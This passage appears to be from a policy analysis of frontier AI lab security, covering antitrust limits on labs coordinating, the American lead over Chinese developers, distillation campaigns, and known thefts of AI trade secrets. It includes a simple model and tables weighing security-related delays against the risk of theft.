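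The case may well fail, but it supports the labs' claim that the legal risk is real. Neither new agency guidance nor the proposed act could have prevented the suit, though under the act a company that proved its defence would win. After a suit like this, a cautious lawyer might also advise a lab not to mention competitors when it explains a delay it chose alone.

### What antitrust experts think

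The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another thought a standards organisation might be able to deal with safety under existing law, and a third preferred government regulation because the leading developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

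An expert who did want guidance objected to letting officials trade off competition against safety at all. Such trade-offs might conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision and would require expertise that antitrust agencies lack. Accepting safety as a justification could also lead officials to consider many other social and economic goals unrelated to competition. At least one respondent would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

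The Chamber, a business lobby, published selected comments without names or totals, so they are a rough guide to expert opinion. It asked about jointly slowing releases, the hardest kind of agreement to defend. Experts who reject an exemption for a joint slowdown may not object to a common security standard, and several of their comments suggest that existing law could allow one.

### Is antitrust an excuse?

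Some critics think the labs exaggerate the antitrust risk. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse". Some supporters of the bill hint at this too. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in a statement released by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they could coordinate without legal risk.

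The labs have cooperated without an exemption. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about threats. Employees of competing labs contributed to the SL5 draft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration if anyone challenged it.

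Company lawyers, however, are paid to avoid even risks that may never materialise. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that, without guidance or a safe harbour, risk-averse legal teams would allow little cooperation between ordinary employees of different labs. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often privately give legal caution as the reason for limited cooperation. It also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may keep the companies from cooperating, and an antitrust exemption would not change either.

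Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint delay, but it hardly explains why a lab has not limited its own outgoing data or started building secure facilities, which it can do without anyone's agreement. A group of labs could test how far the law restricts them by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on an open, voluntary security standard with outside inspectors. If the department refused or took a year to answer, the case for legislation would be much stronger.

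### European law

Labs that sell in Europe also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit production or technical development. Companies can defend an agreement if they prove that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. These conditions give labs a clearer list of arguments than American law does, but a joint delay would still be hard to justify as technical progress.

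Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a common standard is normally acceptable if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and compliance is voluntary. A binding minimum security standard would fail the last condition, so the labs would need to defend it on its merits.

Labs would also have to avoid agreeing on a maximum level of security. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. Labs that agreed to reach SL3 and go no further would be making a similar agreement. An antitrust exemption from Congress would not protect them in Europe.

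## Whether competition with China argues for stricter security

Neither an American law nor an agreement between American labs would bind developers in China. Some people conclude that strict security would slow American labs while their main foreign rivals carried on. Others think China is the best reason to accept the delay, because a lead is worth little if a spy service can copy the models behind it. Both sides want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about how likely theft is, how much of the lead it would erase, and how much strict security would use up.

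### Protecting a lead or spending it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected American labs to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their secrets, and thought those secrets would help China at least as much as a computing cluster ten times larger. He accepted that strict security slows research, and that a lab that gave up 10 percent of its speed might lose ground to other American labs. But if every lab slowed by that much, he argued, the country would still advance at 90 percent of full speed and would keep its lead because its secrets had not been stolen.

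Aschenbrenner also argued that waiting to tighten security would make the delay worse, because the government would eventually insist on strict security, and labs that introduced it all at once would lose more time than labs that had improved step by step. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their secrets and still compete fiercely even though a competitor could learn their advantage in an hour's conversation. Those firms, however, don't have to protect terabytes of model weights from a foreign government.

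AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a foreign developer that copies only public models will stay behind, because labs test and use their strongest models internally for months before selling access. To catch up, the developer would have to steal the internal models.

Few writers say that labs should leave their models unprotected, and the case against strict security appears mostly as a concession or as a reason for weaker rules. AI Frontiers concedes that isolated networks could slow development and put off talented staff, so that less secure companies might reach the most powerful AI first. Mitch and colleagues also worried that strict American requirements would help Chinese competitors. The White House acted on this kind of concern in May 2026, when it withdrew a draft order that gave the government 90 days to review new models. The final order allowed 30 days, a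 change that The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* attributes to fears about competitiveness with China. The order concerned testing before release, but officials were weighing the same trade-off between caution and speed.

According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, it is a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Its evidence is that the gap with China narrowed during three years of restrictions on advanced chips. The article is about export controls, but if it is right, keeping models secret may not preserve a lead for long either. However, the gap might have narrowed even faster without the restrictions, which weakens the chip example.

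### How much delay is worth accepting

Suppose American labs are *L* months ahead, and a theft would erase the whole lead. The chance of such a theft is *p*₀ if they do not harden their security and *p*₁ if they do. Hardening delays them by *d* months. Their expected lead is then

without hardening: (1 − *p*₀)*L*

with hardening: (1 − *p*₁)(*L* − *d*).

Hardening leaves them further ahead on average when

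*d* < *L*(*p*₀ − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₁).

With a six-month lead, if stricter security cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent, it is worth any delay shorter than 2.7 months. If only one lab tightens its security, a spy can steal a similar model from another, so the chance of losing the lead to theft might fall only to 45 percent. Stricter security would then justify a delay of no more than about half a month. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

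| Lead | Longest worthwhile delay if theft risk falls from 50% to 10% | If it falls only to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 6 months | 2.7 months | 0.5 months |
| 12 months | 5.3 months | 1.1 months |
| 18 months | 8.0 months | 1.6 months |

Strict security would slow a lab continuously rather than delay it once. A lab that works *s* percent more slowly loses *s* percent of a month's progress every month. The next table shows how long a lab with a six-month lead could work under strict security before the accumulated delay reached the most it should accept.

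| Speed lost by hardening | Time until the delay is too long, if risk falls to 10% | If it falls only to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.4 years | 18 months |
| 10% | 27 months | 5.5 months |
| 14% | 19 months | 3.9 months |
| 50% | 5.3 months | 1.1 months |

At Aschenbrenner's 10 percent, hardening by every lab would be a good bargain for more than two years. (The table holds the chance of theft fixed. Over a longer period spies would have more opportunities, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

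Aschenbrenner's comparison between 90 percent of an edge and none of it assumes that theft is certain without strict security and impossible with it. Under that assumption the formula gives *L*, the whole lead, so any shorter delay would be worthwhile. But Aschenbrenner did not think a private company could make theft impossible. He cited a security expert who estimated that, even after a private company's crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority.

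Even imperfect security can justify a long delay if theft is otherwise very likely. If stricter security cuts the risk of theft from 90 to 60 percent, the labs' chance of keeping their lead rises from 10 to 40 percent. They could then give up 4.5 months of a six-month lead without reducing their expected lead.

### What the formula omits

A theft might erase only part of the lead, because the thief still needs chips to run the model and engineers to improve it. If a theft erased half of the remaining lead, the longest worthwhile delay in the six-month example would fall from 2.7 months to 1.3. If only one lab tightened its security, the longest worthwhile delay for that lab would be about six days.

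Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that Chinese spies had fully penetrated the American labs and were downloading all their research and code every night. If so, the American lead has survived constant theft. But the lead might be much longer without the theft, and stricter security would then lengthen it. The formula also leaves out this possible benefit.

The value of a month of lead may also depend on how long the lead is. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one or two years would give American labs time to make very powerful AI safe, while one or two months would leave no room for caution. Suppose that any lead under three months is useless. A country with a six-month lead could then spend three months on security without losing anything that mattered, but a country with a four-month lead could spend only one, however likely theft was.

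The formula treats the lab and the country as one, but the country's lead does not shrink if a single lab tightens security while an equally advanced American rival continues at full speed. In the six-month example, the expected national lead rises slightly, from 3 months to 3.3, no matter how much the more secure lab slows down. Only that lab is delayed, so the government has a reason to want it to tighten security alone, even when the lab does not.

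Finally, secure weights would keep models from other possible thieves as well as China, including North Korea, Iran and criminals, who could do great harm without ever leading the AI race. The counterargument, discussed earlier, is that better security might encourage labs to race.

### Estimates of the lead

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation helped cut that lead to four to six months, according to Just Security. Meserole represents companies that want help against distillation, but government tests give similar figures.

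*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable substitute for comparing the United States and China. The institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on the short tasks as a Claude model released four months earlier, and got as far in the simulated attack as one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

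AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general ability at four to eight months, based on outside data. In May 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported a US Commerce Department analysis that found DeepSeek V4 Pro, another leading Chinese model, to be about eight months behind.

| Source | What it compares | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Meserole, reported by Just Security | American and foreign models | 4 to 6 months, once 12 to 18 |
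| AISI, hacking tests | Closed and open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, once 6 to 10 |
| AISI, trends report | Closed and open-weight models, general ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Commerce Department, reported by Axios | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |

Given the same theft risks as before, a lead of four to eight months would justify a delay of 1.8 to 3.6 months if every lab tightened its security, but only 0.4 to 0.7 months if one lab did so alone.

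Estimates of the gap depend on the test. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, compared with the Commerce Department's estimate of eight months. But in the simulated attack it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not at the frontier when it was new. AISI also warned that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which uses the Arena leaderboard, a ranking of models by the answers people prefer. On that leaderboard, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. This confirms that the gap is narrowing but does not show how many months it would take to close.

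These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. If an American lab uses a model internally for three months before release, and Chinese labs match it five months after release, the internal lead is eight months. Someone who copied the weights on the first day of internal use would gain all eight months, while someone who had to wait for the public version could save at most the last five. Weight security therefore protects more of the lead than public comparisons suggest, provided the Chinese labs are not also holding back stronger models.

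### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation bypasses weight security because the copier uses the model as a customer, opening accounts and collecting answers to large numbers of carefully chosen questions. How well this works depends partly on how many answers the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Meserole told a House subcommittee that copying a model's abilities does not copy its safeguards (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

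Chinese companies have done this on a large scale. Anthropic has reported that three of them used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and made 16 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI companies. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* and called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, was more cautious that April in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), which said distillation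 was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up. Distillation mostly supplies training data for one part of a much longer process and cannot copy a whole model.

The agencies may have secret evidence, but in public they infer the importance of distillation from its scale and sophistication. They describe billions of tokens, while Toner notes that labs train frontier models on trillions of words. Ten billion out of ten trillion would be a tenth of a percent, though a small amount of excellent data can improve a model a lot. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1.

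The agencies' strongest example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they say the company trained on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, and the export controls interrupted sales for 19 days. AISI expected Moonshot to publish K3's weights at the end of July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot gained useful data from a model that had been on sale for only about a month.

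Labs can block suspicious accounts, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers such accounts receive. Toner warns that stricter screening would also catch legitimate customers and might take staff away from detecting cyberattacks. A lab could instead limit a new model to trusted partners for a while. But Just Security points out that if several American companies sell similar models, access to any one of them may be enough. This is one reason labs want the law to let them act together.

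### People, publications and independent discovery

Even a lab that sold nothing would lose part of its lead over time. Toner notes that researchers who move to another company or country often take algorithmic insights with them. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that the Chinese company ByteDance emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper, offering them senior jobs. Vetting may identify spies, but it does not stop honest employees from leaving for a competitor.

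Until a few years ago, labs also published most of their methods. Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2024 the leading labs had stopped publishing their main advances, so he expected the gap between them and everyone else to widen. The estimates above suggest that it has narrowed instead. Theft and distillation could explain this, but so could good research in China. Toner calls Chinese AI scientists "genuinely innovative" and warns against policies that assume they can only copy.

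OpenAI's secrecy about o1 did not delay others for long. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months after o1. DeepSeek may have used some distilled data, but knowing that such a model was possible would have helped researchers decide what to try.

Some cases of rapid catching up are less impressive than they appear. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5, an "Opus-like" model, within a week of Claude Opus 4.6, and says that nothing suggested copying. (The September advisory later accused Z.ai of distilling other American models.) A week is too short to build such a model, so Z.ai must have done most of the work beforehand. But in AISI's tests, Z.ai matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks only with an improved version of GLM-5, released four months after Opus 4.6.

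Secrecy can still work when a rival is unlikely to make the discovery alone. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear reaction. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed their bomb project. The project had other serious problems, including far less money than the American one, but withholding the measurement had almost no downside for the Americans. A lab that identifies the few insights its rivals are least likely to find could protect those strictly and do most of its research without strict security.

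### Why protection buys only time

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models what happens after someone first demonstrates a dangerous AI ability. Each government, company or group compares the value of having the ability with the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more of them find it worthwhile. The authorities then have to watch and stop a growing number, which may eventually be more than they can sustain, so controls can fail even if nobody weakens them.

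A small calculation shows how this limits a control that raises the cost. If the cost of reproducing a model falls threefold each year, a control that multiplies the cost by *k* delays a would-be buyer by

ln *k* / ln 3 years.

Doubling the cost adds a delay of about seven and a half months, tripling it adds a year, and a tenfold increase adds just over two years. These figures use the earlier estimate of threefold yearly progress in algorithms alone, so better chips would shorten the delays.

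Running costs can also fall quickly. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released five months later ($12.50 against $0.28).

The same reasoning applies to weight security. Theft removes almost all of the cost of reproducing a model, so exposed weights would undermine any other control. But even perfect protection would keep an ability exclusive only until someone else could afford to build it. Sytsma therefore recommends using that time to develop safeguards and defences, and to control the other things a person needs to cause harm with an AI ability. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials.

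The value of a lead depends on what the country does with it. If software companies use a six-month lead to repair flaws that a new model has found, the lead could justify a large delay in research. It would be worth less to the public, though perhaps not to the labs, if labs used the time only to build a still stronger model.

### What thieves are known to have taken

The documented thefts from American AI companies involve information about how to build models rather than the weights of a leading model.

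In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company's researchers designed their models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, according to AI Frontiers. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading labs. Toner said much of the stolen data could probably help train advanced models.

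The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has the clearest link to China. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips. He had copied the material into a notes program, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and that Ding is appealing.

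In another case, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, after the company found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI says it lost no weights, source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Counterintelligence officials assisted the investigation, but prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed the engineer, who is presumed innocent.

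A tight limit on outgoing data would have done little to prevent most of these thefts, because thousands of pages fit into a few megabytes and a recorder can work without the company's network. Stricter vetting, closer monitoring of staff and rooms without microphones might have helped more, but they are also more disruptive to research.

The record probably understates the danger, because there is no court case when a spy service steals weights without being detected. It also doesn't support Aschenbrenner's strongest claim, since there is no public evidence that any of these incidents let a Chinese lab close the gap.

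### American policy since 2025

The Trump administration has treated security as part of winning the AI race with China, while trying not to slow the labs. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies. In April 2026 the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation. On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as an order to speed up the use of AI by national security agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that it also directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries.

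This approach suits both sides of the dispute as long as the government pays for the protection or shares intelligence. Warning a lab about a planned break-in takes none of its researchers' time. But the public measures do not require every lab to reach SL4, so a lab that tightens its security alone should still accept only about half a month's delay.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that Chinese labs stay close mainly by exploiting gaps in American chip controls and by distilling American models. It wrote that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed both routes. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these measures, and the *Lawfare* article's account of the chip controls is a reason for doubt. If the estimate is right, though, closing both routes would make it easier to accept the delay from strict security. With a lead of 18 months, a delay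 of up to eight months would be worthwhile if every lab adopted strict security.

### Chinese controls and the talks with Washington

The complaint that strict security would burden only American labs is largely accurate today. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so foreign spies have no need to steal them. Little public evidence shows how well these companies protect what they don't publish. AI Frontiers notes that researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases in January 2025, which suggests that its security was not strict.

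The formula helps to explain the difference. A country with no lead can't lose one to theft, so no delay from stricter security is worth accepting. That could change if a Chinese lab moved ahead, or developed an ability that the government wanted to protect.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

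These rules cover transfers and, as reported, do not require a lab to isolate its network or check its code. They may slow foreign sales without slowing experiments. But they show that China's government thinks some of its AI is worth keeping in the country, which could lead to stricter protection later.

In principle, the United States and China could agree not to steal from each other's labs. In May 2026, according to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China's account emphasised human control of AI. Bessent also described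 an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that it did not appear in any written statement.

None of these public accounts describes a promise about stealing weights or about distillation. An earlier promise gives limited grounds for hope that one would hold. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. A new agreement would be at least as hard to check, because a government can deny directing a theft and a lab may never discover it. American labs would therefore have little reason to relax their defences because of it.

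### Facts that would favour each side

Evidence that strict security slows development by only a few percent would do most to strengthen the case for it. Labs are reportedly building mock secure data centres, which could be used to measure the slowdown. With a six-month lead and the theft risks used above, a 3 percent slowdown would be acceptable for years if every lab adopted strict security. Evidence that labs' internal models are much further ahead than their public ones would also strengthen the case, because competitors cannot copy internal models through distillation.

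The case for stricter security would weaken if the mock data centres showed a slowdown nearer 50 percent, or if one leading lab refused to tighten security while the others did. It would also weaken if Chinese labs soon matched abilities that American labs had never offered to the public, and investigators found no sign of theft. That would suggest that independent discovery was closing the gap, and that securing model weights could protect only a small part of the lead.

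The model whose release Anthropic postponed in November is a partial test. Outsiders cannot distil it in the usual way until the company releases it. If a Chinese lab matched it within a few weeks of its release, most of the work must have come from the lab's own research, from earlier models or from a leak. American counterintelligence would have to find out which, because only a leak would call for stricter security.
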